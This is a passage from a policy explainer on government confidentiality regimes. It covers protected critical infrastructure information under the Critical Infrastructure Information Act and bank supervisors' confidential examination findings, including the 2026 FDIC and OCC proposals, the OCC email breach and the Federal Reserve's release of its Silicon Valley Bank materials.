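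The criminal penalty applies only to federal officers and employees, although other laws may cover contractors and state officials. The Act also creates no private right to sue, so the dam's owner could not use it to recover damages after a leak. The owner could probably still ask a court to block a planned release as contrary to law, as Chrysler did.

### Exceptions

Officials may use PCII to investigate or prosecute a crime. The regulation allows them to share it with state, local and foreign governments for this purpose, if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure. If the engineers' report showed that the dam's managers had bribed an inspector, the company could not keep it from prosecutors by marking it as PCII.

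Federal officials may also disclose PCII to Congress, its committees on matters within their jurisdiction, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. When he signed the law, President Bush said the executive branch did not read this exception as a duty to share. Stevens thought it unlikely that the criminal penalties applied to members of Congress, so a company has less protection once a committee has its report. An official who discloses PCII to Congress or for a criminal case must tell the program manager in writing at the same time, but the regulation does not require anyone to tell the company.

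Under a broader exception, the Act does not stop a regulator, a state or a private person from getting the same facts in another lawful way and using them as the law allows. If the dam safety regulator has the power to demand security tests, it can demand the engineers' report from the company and act on that copy. In 2012 Congress added that federal employees may disclose independently obtained information under the whistleblower law. An official who learned of a danger only by reading PCII has fewer options, but the regulation allows disclosure to the department's inspector general.

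Companies cannot meet a reporting duty by volunteering the information to the PCII program. If a law requires the dam's owner to file an annual safety report with another agency, the owner must still file it, and that agency's copy is not PCII.

However, a submission counts as voluntary as long as the Department of Homeland Security did not use its own legal power to compel it. The statute also excludes information that companies submit for licenses or permits or during regulatory proceedings, but the department's regulation limits this exclusion to matters before the department itself. The dam's owner could therefore send a second copy of its annual report to the PCII program, and that copy could qualify if it was not customarily public.

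### Who may see PCII

According to CISA, users of PCII must work for a government or one of its contractors, have homeland security duties, need the specific information for their work, and complete training every year. State and local employees and contractors' staff must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. The regulation calls for background checks where practicable, but officials can waive them in an emergency.

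Each agency that works with PCII appoints an officer to supervise how its staff handle it. The program tracks every submission by its number and records who receives it. Anyone who suspects a loss or leak must report it immediately, and the program must then tell the company unless doing so could hamper an investigation or harm law enforcement or national security. The general law on government records doesn't give developers comparable access rules.

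CISA's leaders and the program office, not the company, decide which federal employees see a submission. In 2006 an organization representing several industries told GAO that companies hesitated to share information for this reason. The program manager was then considering letting companies name the users who should or should not receive their information, and had already done so for some submissions. The current regulation still leaves the decision with the government.

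### How much companies used it

GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) found that the program had received only 289 submissions from its opening in February 2004 to January 2006. Officials had validated 266, rejected 14 and were still reviewing eight, and one company had withdrawn its submission. They had trained about 750 people to use PCII, most of them inside the department. Only two outside bodies, the state of Maryland and a food safety center at the Food and Drug Administration, were fully accredited to receive and store PCII.

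The Act's protection persuaded at least two owners to share useful information they would otherwise have withheld. The department's cybersecurity staff told GAO that one submission had been important to an investigation and that its owner would not have provided it without that protection. In the other case, a state refused to share information with federal emergency managers until the program could protect it. The managers then used the information to develop general advice on dam security.

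Most of the problems GAO found had little to do with the wording of the protections. The department had not told companies what information it needed or what it would do with it, so they were taking a risk without being able to see what they would get in return. The program's managers said companies would not know what to submit until agencies worked out their needs, while another official said the department could not easily decide how to use the information until it had received more. The department had not used any PCII to issue a public warning. Its intelligence analysts concentrated on immediate threats and did not find reports about vulnerabilities essential.

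Companies also had doubts about the law, since no court had yet ruled on the Act and the department was still working under interim rules. They feared leaks and regulatory action. Some bypassed the program. The Register (2005) reported that an information technology industry group was sharing vulnerability and attack data with the department outside the PCII office, after removing anything that identified particular companies. This worked for data that was still useful without names, but an engineers' report on one dam would lose most of its value without them.

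The Department of Homeland Security (2006) replaced the interim rules with final ones that September, which settled one of the doubts GAO had reported. CISA now also takes submissions through partner agencies, which some industries had wanted in 2006 because they already had relationships with them.

GAO's counts are twenty years old and cover only the program's first two years, so they are weak evidence of its present size. CISA's *PCII Program Outreach Products* (2025) shows that the program is still active, with new submission forms and yearly training, but doesn't give the number of submissions or users. GAO's counts are better evidence of how such a program starts. An agency that opens one without saying what information it wants should expect a slow start, even with strong legal protection.

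### The government's copy and the company's copy

The best-known court test of the Act involved a county government rather than a private company. In June 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, asked Santa Clara County for its "basemap", an electronic map showing land parcels, streets, buildings and property data. The county sold the map to buyers who signed nondisclosure agreements, and the group calculated that the parcel data for the whole county would cost about $250,000. The group wanted the map for the cost of copying and sued under California's public records law when the county refused.

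After losing in the trial court, Santa Clara County argued that federal law barred it from releasing the map because the Department of Homeland Security had validated it as protected critical infrastructure information (PCII). The county also said the map would help terrorists find the pipes that carry San Francisco's water supply. A California appeals court rejected the federal-law argument in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (McAdams, 2009). The Critical Infrastructure Information Act bars a state or local government from releasing PCII that someone has "provided" to it. No one had provided the map to the county, which had made it and submitted it to the department, so the federal restrictions did not apply to the county's own copy.

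The court therefore did not have to decide whether the Act overrides California's records law. It weighed the security risk under state law and found that the risk did not justify secrecy. An expert for the group said the map showed the strips of land above the pipes rather than the pipes themselves, and that their location was available elsewhere. The court upheld the order to release the map and left only the county's fee to be settled.

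CISA now gives submitters the same general warning that PCII protections apply to the information the government holds, not to the copy the submitter keeps. A state or local body that submits a document may therefore still have to release the original. The decision poses less risk to a private company, because public records laws usually don't let people demand a company's own files. But plaintiffs can demand those files in a lawsuit, and the court did not have to decide how the Act treats those requests.

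### Can a company hide embarrassing facts by submitting them?

Open-government groups suspected from the start that companies would use the program to hide things. If the dam's owner had ignored its engineers for years, it could send their report to the department. When the floodgates opened and water destroyed a town, the owner could then claim that nobody was allowed to use the report against it. Stevens reports that public interest groups worried the Act could shield owners from liability under environmental, consumer protection, civil rights and other laws. The Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, objected that the 2006 rules would protect categories of information without individual review, and that companies could submit long documents containing only some sensitive material without separating out the rest.

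The exception for independently obtained information largely prevents companies from hiding information by submitting it to the department. Regulators can still demand the report from the company, reporters can interview its engineers, and prosecutors can use even the government's copy. McAdams quoted a commentator as saying that companies cannot use the department as a "black hole" for information that would otherwise have come out. The public is no worse off if it had no way of getting the report before the company submitted it.

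Other safeguards are weaker than they seem. The Act protects information from use in civil actions only if the company submitted it in good faith, but the regulation treats validation as conclusive proof of good faith and does not tell officials to check the company's motives. Validation also seems easy to get. In the program's first two years, officials approved 266 of the 280 submissions they decided on, and they later validated a map that Santa Clara County was selling.

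The hardest case is the lawsuit after the flood. CISA advises that a company's own copy is unprotected, which seems to mean that the townspeople could demand the engineers' report from the dam's owner and show it to a jury. But the department's regulation bans the use in civil actions even of "drafts or copies of PCII retained by the submitter", and the ban covers pretrial discovery as well as trial evidence. Read literally, the regulation would let the owner keep an old and damaging report out of court by sending a copy to the department.

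The townspeople have the better argument under the statute, which preserves any third party's ability to obtain information in other lawful ways and to use it. Asking a company for its own records in discovery is an ordinary example. Stevens also concluded that the ban does not apply when a party obtains the information independently of the department. The owner could reply that the ban covers the information itself and not just one copy of it. That argument is stronger for an assessment written specially for the government than for a report that already existed.

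In 2003 Stevens expected courts to defer to the department's reasonable reading of any ambiguity in the Act, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). A judge would now decide independently whether the regulation exceeds what the Act allows, and the owner could not count on winning.

The objection is stronger when the embarrassing facts are about the government. Suppose the department received the engineers' report three years before the flood and did nothing. The townspeople might get the report from the company, but the department's copy, anything its staff wrote from it, and the fact that the company had submitted it would all be exempt from FOIA. Opponents warned Congress in 2002 that the exemption would hide how the department did one of its most important jobs. To address this, the Act provides for oversight by Congress and GAO, and the regulation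 adds the inspector general. They can examine the file, but someone has to think to ask them, and the public cannot check their work against the original report.

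## How do bank supervisors keep examination findings confidential?

Unlike the critical infrastructure program, bank supervisors don't have to persuade companies to share what they know, because a bank cannot lawfully refuse an examination. Supervisors keep their findings confidential mainly to avoid panicking depositors and to keep bankers frank with examiners.

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) includes examination reports, ratings and related correspondence between a bank and its supervisor. Unusually, the rules on CSI bind the bank as well as the government. A bank generally needs its supervisor's permission to show outsiders its own examination report, even if the report is favorable.

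### What examiners see and what they write

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, works with the states to supervise most other state-chartered banks.

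Supervisors conduct a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and teams of examiners have long worked inside the largest banks all year. Examiners read loan files, board minutes, internal audits and security tests, and they question staff.

Suppose examiners reviewing a regional bank conclude that it has lent too much against office buildings and that its managers don't understand the risk. They report this to the bank's board and list the problems the bank must fix. They also rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) overall and on its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market swings. Often the bank fixes the problems, the examiners check, and no outsider hears of it. If the bank doesn't fix them, the supervisor can issue a formal order, which Congress generally requires the supervisor to publish.

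### Why the bank can't show people its own report

The agencies' confidentiality rules are in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, at part 4 for the OCC, part 261 for the Federal Reserve and part 309 for the FDIC. The agencies have traditionally treated an examination report as their own property, including the copy in the bank's files.

The OCC's current rule lets a bank share its examination report with people officially connected to it, such as directors, employees, lawyers and auditors, when its business requires it. The bank must ask the OCC before sharing the report with almost anyone else. The FDIC's rule is stricter. According to *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a bank may share some examination material with its parent company but needs prior approval for nearly every other disclosure outside the bank. As written, the rule requires approval even for showing the report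 to the bank's outside lawyers.

The restriction covers favorable findings too. In 2005 the banking agencies reminded banks not to reveal their ratings to insurers, some of which had been asking for them when pricing liability cover for directors and officers. If banks could reveal good ratings, customers and insurers would soon infer that any bank that kept quiet had a bad one.

A bank can still discuss its own business. For example, a regional bank can tell investors how much it has lent against office buildings, and securities law may require it to if its shares trade publicly. But it cannot tell them that examiners think its managers don't understand the risk.

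It is harder to tell which of the bank's own files are confidential. The OCC's proposal to rewrite its rules (2026) gives the example of a business plan. The plan on the bank's computers belongs to the bank, which can show it to anyone, but the copy it gives examiners is CSI. The bank's copy is also CSI if the bank wrote the document in response to the supervisor's questions, or if the document summarizes the supervisor's criticisms. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), doubts that this settles the difficult cases and points to internal documents that discuss regulatory or compliance problems. Minutes of a board meeting about office loans, for example, could easily mix the bank's own figures with what the examiners said about them.

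Because the OCC claims to own confidential examination information, its current rule also warns that unauthorized disclosure may violate 18 U.S.C. 641, which punishes the theft or misuse of government property. But a court may not regard a regulator's confidential information as property under that law. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), an employee had leaked a Medicare agency's plans for payment rates, and hedge fund traders had used them. The federal appeals court in New York held that the plans were not a "thing of value" under Section 641. The OCC now wants to drop the warning because, it says, recent rulings have put such prosecutions in doubt and the threat deters banks from lawful sharing. It would also limit its ownership claim to information that it holds or whose further disclosure it restricts.

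### Exemption 8

If a reporter requests the regional bank's report under FOIA, the supervisor can withhold it under Exemption 8. The exemption covers material "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that an agency supervising financial institutions prepares or uses.

The leading case is *Consumers Union v. Heimann* (1978). Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, had asked the Comptroller for records from examinations of banks' compliance with the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. Such records have more to do with the treatment of borrowers than with whether a bank might fail, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused to narrow the exemption. It found that Congress had deliberately written broad language, and that the exemption was meant to protect banks from a loss of public confidence if examiners'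 frank opinions came out and to protect the working relationship between banks and supervisors. Two years later, the same court applied the exemption to a report on a bank that had already closed.

Exemption 8 is much simpler for the company than Exemption 4. It applies regardless of whether the bank customarily keeps the information private, whether the agency promised confidentiality, or who wrote the document. It covers an examiner's notes and scores as well as the bank's loan files, whereas Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own test scores.

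The 2016 requirement to foresee harm also applies to Exemption 8, but an agency can usually meet it by explaining how disclosure would make bankers or examiners less candid. The duty to keep examination records secret comes from the agencies' own rules and from criminal laws, including the Trade Secrets Act and a statute that punishes examiners who reveal a bank's borrowers without permission.

### When shareholders sue

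Exemption 8 doesn't stop a subpoena. If the office loans go bad and the regional bank's share price collapses, shareholders may sue, claiming managers hid the risk. The examination report would be very useful to them because it shows the managers had been warned.

The supervisor's main defense is the bank examination privilege, which judges developed. The same Washington court set it out in *In re Subpoena Served upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992), after shareholders suing over a bank's alleged securities fraud subpoenaed its supervisors. The court described supervision as a continuing exchange in which regulators comment and banks respond. It recognized a limited privilege because it reasoned that this exchange works only if both sides are candid.

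The privilege covers the supervisor's opinions and recommendations, and the bank's responses to them. It doesn't cover purely factual material, unless the facts can't be separated from the opinions. In the example, the examiners' count of office loans would have to be disclosed, but their view that management didn't understand the risk would probably be protected.

Even an opinion may have to be disclosed if the plaintiff shows good cause. Judges weigh the document's relevance, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, the seriousness of the case, the government's role in it, and how much disclosure would make officials timid in future. The shareholders could argue that nothing else would prove so clearly that the managers had been warned. The supervisor could reply that board minutes and internal emails might prove what the managers knew about the loans without revealing what examiners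 thought.

The privilege belongs to the supervisor, so the bank can't waive it. But plaintiffs usually ask the bank for its copy of the findings, and the agencies' rules require the bank to refuse and refer the plaintiffs to the agency. *In re Bankers Trust* (1995) tested these rules. Procter & Gamble sued Bankers Trust over losses on derivatives, contracts whose value depended on interest rates, and wanted documents related to the Federal Reserve's supervision of the bank. The Federal Reserve's rules forbade the bank to hand them over.

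The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Congress had not given the Federal Reserve the power to make a company defy the federal rules on discovery. The bank had the documents, so a judge could order it to produce them even if they were called the Federal Reserve's property. But the court said the Federal Reserve must have a chance to claim the privilege before the bank disclosed anything. Some trial courts have deferred more to the agency and made plaintiffs apply to it first.

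In practice, a supervisor can insist on a chance to oppose disclosure, but a court may overrule it. Under the OCC's proposal, a bank could comply with a federal court order as long as the OCC had been given a chance to oppose it. The FDIC would still require litigants to ask its general counsel before they served a subpoena, but it would publish the factors the general counsel considers, including the public interest. A litigant who was refused could ask for reconsideration within ten business days and then go to court.

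### The bank's legal advice

Examiners sometimes ask for documents that the bank's lawyers wrote. For example, before lending against office buildings, the regional bank might have asked its lawyers for a memo on whether its disclosures to investors were adequate. Outside banking, giving that memo to an agency would usually waive attorney-client privilege, and the shareholders could then demand it.

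Congress changed the rule for banks in 2006 so that giving privileged information to a banking supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive the privilege against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). The provision covers federal, state and foreign banking supervisors and, since 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Another law, 12 U.S.C. 1821(t), lets the federal banking agencies share privileged material with each other and with other federal agencies without waiving the privilege.

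These laws preserve only a privilege that already exists, so giving an ordinary risk report to an examiner doesn't make it privileged. Section 1828(x) doesn't preserve the privilege against the supervisor that receives the memo. It also doesn't settle an old argument over whether examiners can demand privileged documents. The agencies say they can, and many bank lawyers disagree.

### Supervisors can act on what they learn

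The supervisor can use what examiners find against the bank, because acting on those findings is the purpose of supervision. The regional bank's supervisor could lower its rating, make it raise more capital, block a merger, fine it or remove its managers. A poor rating can also raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance. If examiners find a pattern of discrimination in lending, the law requires the supervisor to refer the bank to the Justice Department.

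The rules for bank examinations are almost the reverse of those for PCII, which regulators may not use against the company that volunteered it. A dam owner could stop submitting reports if the government started using them in penalty cases, whereas a bank is legally required to let examiners in, regardless of how they used the last report. Confidentiality still makes the process less painful for the bank, because it can often fix a problem before customers hear about it.

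Legal power doesn't guarantee candor, though, because a bank can give examiners every file they ask for without mentioning a worry that isn't in any of them. The OCC gives this as a reason to keep strong confidentiality, even as it proposes to relax the rules. It argues that if findings leaked freely, customers and investors might leave, banks would become less open, and examiners would hesitate to criticize. The argument is plausible, but the OCC's proposal supports it with the agency's experience, not with any measurement of how much candor depends on secrecy.

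### The 2026 proposals

On June 30, 2026, the FDIC published a proposal to let banks share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with more people without asking first. The OCC issued a similar proposal on August 3.

The FDIC's main argument is that prior approval takes time and seems to achieve little for the many requests it routinely approves. It has not significantly revised its rules in about 30 years. The OCC argues that secrecy can hinder good supervision. If examiners criticize software that an outside company runs for a bank, the company may have to fix the software, but the bank can't freely share the criticism with the company. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), a law firm's analysis, similarly describes the rules on confidential supervisory information as an obstacle to managing risk between banks and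 their financial technology partners.

Mergers are another problem, because a buyer wants to know whether examiners have found serious faults in the bank it is about to buy and whether it will be able to fix them. The OCC says buyers want confidential supervisory information so badly that the current rules create an incentive to get around them.

The OCC would formally define CSI for the first time, as information that it may withhold under Exemption 8 or, because of the bank examination privilege, under Exemption 5. The FDIC would keep a broader category of "confidential information". The two proposals would allow sharing without prior approval as follows:

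| Recipient | FDIC proposal | OCC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates (companies under common control with the bank) | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement | Yes, with no confidentiality agreement |
| Service providers | Yes, with an agreement | Yes, with an agreement, if they are incorporated in the US and the bank logs what it shares |
| Majority shareholders | Yes, with an agreement | Not yet, but the agency is considering it |
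| Candidates for top jobs | After a job offer, with an agreement | During interviews, one candidate at a time, with an agreement and the board's approval |
| Possible merger partners | Other insured banks only, up to three in five years, with an agreement. The cap ends once the banks sign a merger agreement | Up to three per deal, during good-faith negotiations, with an agreement |
| Nonprofits and trade associations | Not proposed, but the agency asks for views | Yes, with an agreement, to compile anonymized data for publication or advocacy |

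The FDIC would also let a bank's parent company share the information on the same terms. The OCC left this out because it doesn't supervise parent companies and would find it hard to check whether they complied, but it is asking for comments on the idea.

Both agencies would rely heavily on confidentiality agreements between the bank and the recipient. The agreement would have to limit what the recipient could do with the information and which of its staff could see it. It would also let the supervisor sue the recipient directly, even though the supervisor hadn't signed it. The OCC would add duties to return or destroy the information when the work ended and to tell the agency about any violation. If someone misused CSI, the OCC could order them to stop using it and to return or destroy it.

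The OCC's terms for service providers would go further by requiring a provider to accept OCC regulation and enforcement as if the bank were doing the work itself. Simpson Thacher expects this to be controversial and to make it harder for banks to hire lawyers, consultants and auditors. A law firm that can already see a client's report under the current OCC rule might well object to becoming subject to the client's regulator.

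The merger conditions also address the risk that outside readers could influence what examiners write. If a deal depended on a bank's next rating, the bank's managers and the buyer would both have a reason to pressure the examiners. The OCC would therefore forbid the parties to mention confidential supervisory information in their agreement, so they couldn't make the deal conditional on a better report. The buyer would also have to acknowledge that the report wasn't written for its benefit and waive any claim against the OCC over errors in it.

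Allowing banks to share their examination reports can also expose them to pressure to do so. A merger partner that knows a bank is free to show its report may treat a refusal as a bad sign. The OCC asks whether its safeguards would stop service providers from demanding confidential supervisory information (CSI) as a condition of doing business. A confidentiality agreement does little to prevent this pressure, since a recipient can force a bank to disclose the information and still comply with the agreement by keeping it secret.

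The proposals could also weaken the privilege in court. If a bank shows its report to three possible buyers, a shareholder who sues later can argue that the report is no longer confidential. The OCC answers that only it can waive the privilege, and that the new recipients share its interest in effective supervision. Perhaps for this reason, it would allow sharing only where "necessary or appropriate for the efficacy of the supervision process", while the FDIC would accept an ordinary business purpose. The OCC's argument seems sound for an affiliate that has to help fix the bank's problems, but weaker for a bidder that wants the report to negotiate a lower price. After *Bankers Trust*, the OCC can't assume that judges will accept its view just because it is in a regulation.

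The OCC would also make it easier for a bank to share CSI with other federal agencies. The bank would notify the OCC, which would have 15 days to object if the recipient was the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and 30 days if it was any other agency. Any agency besides those two would first have to demand the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. Developers that work with CAISI have no general rule like this governing where their material goes next.

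### What the public would get

Comptroller Jonathan Gould presented the OCC's proposal partly as a way to improve public understanding of banks and their supervision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC proposes new requirements for releasing confidential information* (2026). But most of the new recipients would be private parties who would have to keep the information confidential. The public would benefit mainly from the anonymized data and the release of old records.

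Both agencies would make records easier to obtain after 25 years, but in different ways. The OCC would stop withholding them from FOIA requesters unless an exemption applied and it had good cause to keep them secret, for example because they contained personal information. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply. The FDIC would let banks themselves disclose its confidential information after 25 years, subject to privacy and trade secret laws, unless the agency told them not to. The rules for PCII have no such time limit.

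Because the release comes after twenty-five years, it is useful mostly to historians and researchers. Anyone who wants to know whether supervisors missed warning signs in a recent bank failure still depends on what the agency chooses to publish, such as the material the Federal Reserve released after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023.

### The Federal Reserve, and what happens next

The Federal Reserve had already relaxed its rules in 2020, after proposing changes in *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2019). Banks it supervises can share confidential supervisory information with affiliates for business purposes, and with outside lawyers, auditors and some other service providers under written agreements, without asking each time. The FDIC and OCC proposals would bring their rules closer to the Federal Reserve's, but would go further on mergers.

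The Federal Reserve may go further. In January 2026 its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said it was reviewing its rules on sharing CSI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). She wanted banks to coordinate better against fraud and saw a risk that secrecy could enable abuse by supervisors. A bank that believes its examiners are treating it unfairly can't freely show outsiders the evidence. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Senator Bill Hagerty has urged the agencies to let banks share CSI in confidence with members of Congress. Neither the FDIC nor the OCC included members of Congress in its list of permitted recipients.

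The comment period for both proposals closed on October 5, 2026, after the FDIC extended its original deadline. Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December, and the Federal Reserve does not appear to have proposed one. Until the FDIC and OCC issue final rules, the banks they supervise need permission before showing their examination reports to a possible merger partner.

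## What happened when bank supervisors' secrecy was tested?

Even if a bank obeys every rule on confidential supervisory information (CSI), hackers can still steal its secrets from its supervisor's computers. Hackers read email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for about 21 months, until February 2025. In 2023, the Federal Reserve itself published much of its confidential file on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed.

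### The breach of the Comptroller's email

On February 11, 2025, Microsoft, which hosted the OCC's mailboxes, warned the agency about unusual activity in an account with administrative powers. The next day, the OCC confirmed that an intruder was using the account to read staff email, and it disabled the account.

The hackers had been in the email system since about May 2023. SecurityWeek, citing Bloomberg, reported that they had compromised 103 accounts and could read roughly 150,000 emails. Banking Dive reported that the accounts included those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors.

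The OCC was slow to grasp how serious the breach was. In its first public notice, on February 26, it said that a "limited number" of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector (OCC, 2025). On April 8, it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. In the OCC's announcement of this, its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to fix "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" that had contributed to the breach (OCC, 2025).

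Banks feared that the hackers had taken more than financial data. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. Some of the material concerns National Security Letters, secret government demands for records in terrorism and espionage cases. In mid-April the agency had not told banks whether the hacked emails contained any such material. Hood's April 14 letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025) confirmed that the intruder had seen supervisory information from banks, but the agency was still reading the emails to find out what they contained.

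None of these accounts describes anyone using the emails against a bank. But the accounts date from the first weeks after the discovery, and a description of a bank's weak points can stay useful to a thief until the bank fixes them.

### How the banks responded

JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Bank of America had too. Citigroup continued to, as it was already under closer supervision because of an OCC order. A source also told Banking Dive that Citigroup had not usually emailed classified information.

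David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the pause signaled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's power to examine banks. That seems too strong, because the banks had refused only one way of delivering information, and examiners working inside them could still see what they needed. But the banks refused despite their legal duty to cooperate, and a company that shares information voluntarily could stop sharing it.

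In June 2025, SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and three other trade groups complained to the Treasury secretary about the OCC's handling of the break-in (SIFMA, 2025). The OCC took almost eight weeks after confirming the break-in to disclose that it involved sensitive information about banks, while banks must report a serious computer incident to their supervisor within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. Some examiners also kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

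The groups also cited the inspector general for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who had found that the bureau did not properly limit which staff could see CSI and had no defined process for telling companies about a breach.

They asked for notice within 72 hours, which a joint working group of regulators and industry had recommended in 2022. They also wanted banks to be able to keep sensitive data on their own systems and let examiners read it there. Banks have other reasons to want supervisors to collect less, and the same letter included a request for fewer and narrower examinations. The complaint was that banks received about 100 requests for information before a typical examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests.

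The OCC has since tightened its security, but its record shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how well an agency protects confidential files. According to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), the agency earned a Level 4 rating, the second highest of five, in its security audit for fiscal 2025. Hackers had access to its email for the first four months of that fiscal year. The rating may reflect repairs made after the breach was discovered, but a bank could not have relied on it as proof that its files were safe.

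Replacing email with a secure portal does not remove the risk either. In February 2026 a good-faith researcher found a flaw in BankNet, the portal banks use to communicate with the OCC. The agency fixed it within a day and concluded from its logs that nobody else had got in and no data had been taken (OCC, 2026). It had asked two security firms to examine BankNet after the email breach, so either they missed the flaw or it appeared later.

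### The July 2026 approach

On July 16, 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC adopted much of what the trade groups had requested. Under their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), examiners first tell a bank that it may flag documents it considers highly sensitive. Examples include network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in), technical details of specific security weaknesses, and plans for replacing top executives.

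The examiners then discuss the documents with the bank and decide whether they qualify. If they do, the examiners may read them on the bank's premises or on its systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy for the supervisory record if they need one and their superiors approve. A bank that disagrees can take its complaint higher in the agency, but not to court, because the statement creates no enforceable rights.

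The industry has overstated the change. The *BPI Statement on Interagency Supervisory Data Collection Guidance*, from the large banks' trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, praised the agencies for making clear that banks can keep control of highly sensitive data on their own systems, but the agencies promised only to consider ways of doing this.

The promise to notify banks also has a loophole. An agency must tell affected banks about a material compromise of CSI as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, unless legal considerations prevent it. The 72 hours begin only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. The FDIC's press release (2026) described the deadline more loosely, as 72 hours "after discovery". The OCC confirmed the intrusion on February 12, 2025, but two months later it was still working out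 whose information the hackers had seen. Had the statement applied then, the 72 hours might not yet have begun for many banks.

### Letting examiners look without giving them a copy

SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that examiners view sensitive data on systems the bank controls, through software the bank hosts, by screen-sharing or on site. If a bank instead emails penetration test results to an examiner, copies may stay in several OCC mailboxes for years, alongside similar reports from other banks, and a thief who breaks into the agency once can collect them all. If the examiner reads the results on the bank's screen, the thief finds only the examiner's notes and perhaps an email arranging the meeting.

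The bank can also block downloads, log what the examiner opens and end access when the work is done. Because the report stays on the bank's system, FOIA normally doesn't cover it. However, the agency keeps the examiner's notes, which could be nearly as sensitive if they describe the report's worst findings.

The main drawback is that the examiner has to trust the bank to show the complete report and to still have it a year later. If the bank then denies that anyone warned it, the examiner's notes are weaker evidence than the report. This is a good reason to let examiners take copies when they need them, although each copy brings back some of the risk.

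Bank-controlled access also helps only if the bank's computers are safer than the agency's. That is plausible for JPMorgan but less obvious for a small bank. The OCC supervises 961 banks, and 695 of them have less than $1 billion in assets. AI institutes face the same choice between access and copies with model weights.

The breach tested security, not the law on CSI, and it showed that rules on who may read a file offer little protection when the agency holding it has insecure email. Even if supervisors had viewed files without copying them, the hackers might still have learned something useful, because much of what supervisors email each other is their own opinion of a bank, which they would have to write down either way.

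### The private warnings to Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups and their investors, collapsed after a run by uninsured depositors that lasted less than 24 hours. California's bank regulator closed it on March 10, 2023. Several lawmakers asked to see the Federal Reserve's confidential communications with the bank to find out what its supervisors had been doing.

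Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on March 28 that a forthcoming review would include CSI so that the public could judge for itself, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). He also discussed some of the bank's ratings in his testimony, which lawyers writing on JD Supra called "highly unusual". On April 28 the Federal Reserve published the review and 25 documents, including examination reports, ratings letters and supervisory warnings. The documents' dates are in the Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*, and Semafor's *Let the blame game begin* summarizes Barr's account of the warnings. Together they give this sequence:

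- **November 2021.** Supervisors sent a letter about the bank's plans for raising cash. They doubted that it could keep funding itself if investors lost confidence.
- **May 2022.** They wrote about its governance and risk management, after finding fault with the board's oversight and with internal audits.
- **August 2022.** They sent a ratings letter, having decided over the summer that the bank was no longer "well managed".
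- **Fall 2022.** They twice took their concerns to its top executives in person.
- **March 10, 2023.** This is the date on a draft memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to fix its problems. The bank closed the same day.

Depositors and shareholders did not know about these warnings, and the bank was not allowed to tell them. The secrecy also protected the supervisors from criticism. The review found that supervisors had misjudged the bank's problems and acted too slowly once they were clear, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Congress could press them on this only after the bank had failed. Representative Juan Vargas told Barr that "it seems like they blew you guys off and you didn't do anything", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fed Official Tells Congress Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure*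 (2023).

The documents are strong evidence that private warnings can fail for 16 months without any outsider noticing. They are weaker evidence about supervision in general, because a bank that heeds its examiners doesn't make the news. As Axios' *The huge question created by SVB's failure* (2023) points out, the best work of bank supervisors stays secret by design. The reviewers also warned that they were writing with hindsight and had less than seven weeks for the review.

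### Who decided to publish

The Federal Reserve's Board released the documents without a court order. It decided that the "substantial public interest" outweighed the need for confidentiality, given the bank's failure and the extraordinary response it had required. The Board did not cite a specific legal provision on the page where it published the documents, but its regulations let it make discretionary disclosures and disclose nonpublic information whenever this is necessary or appropriate to its work.

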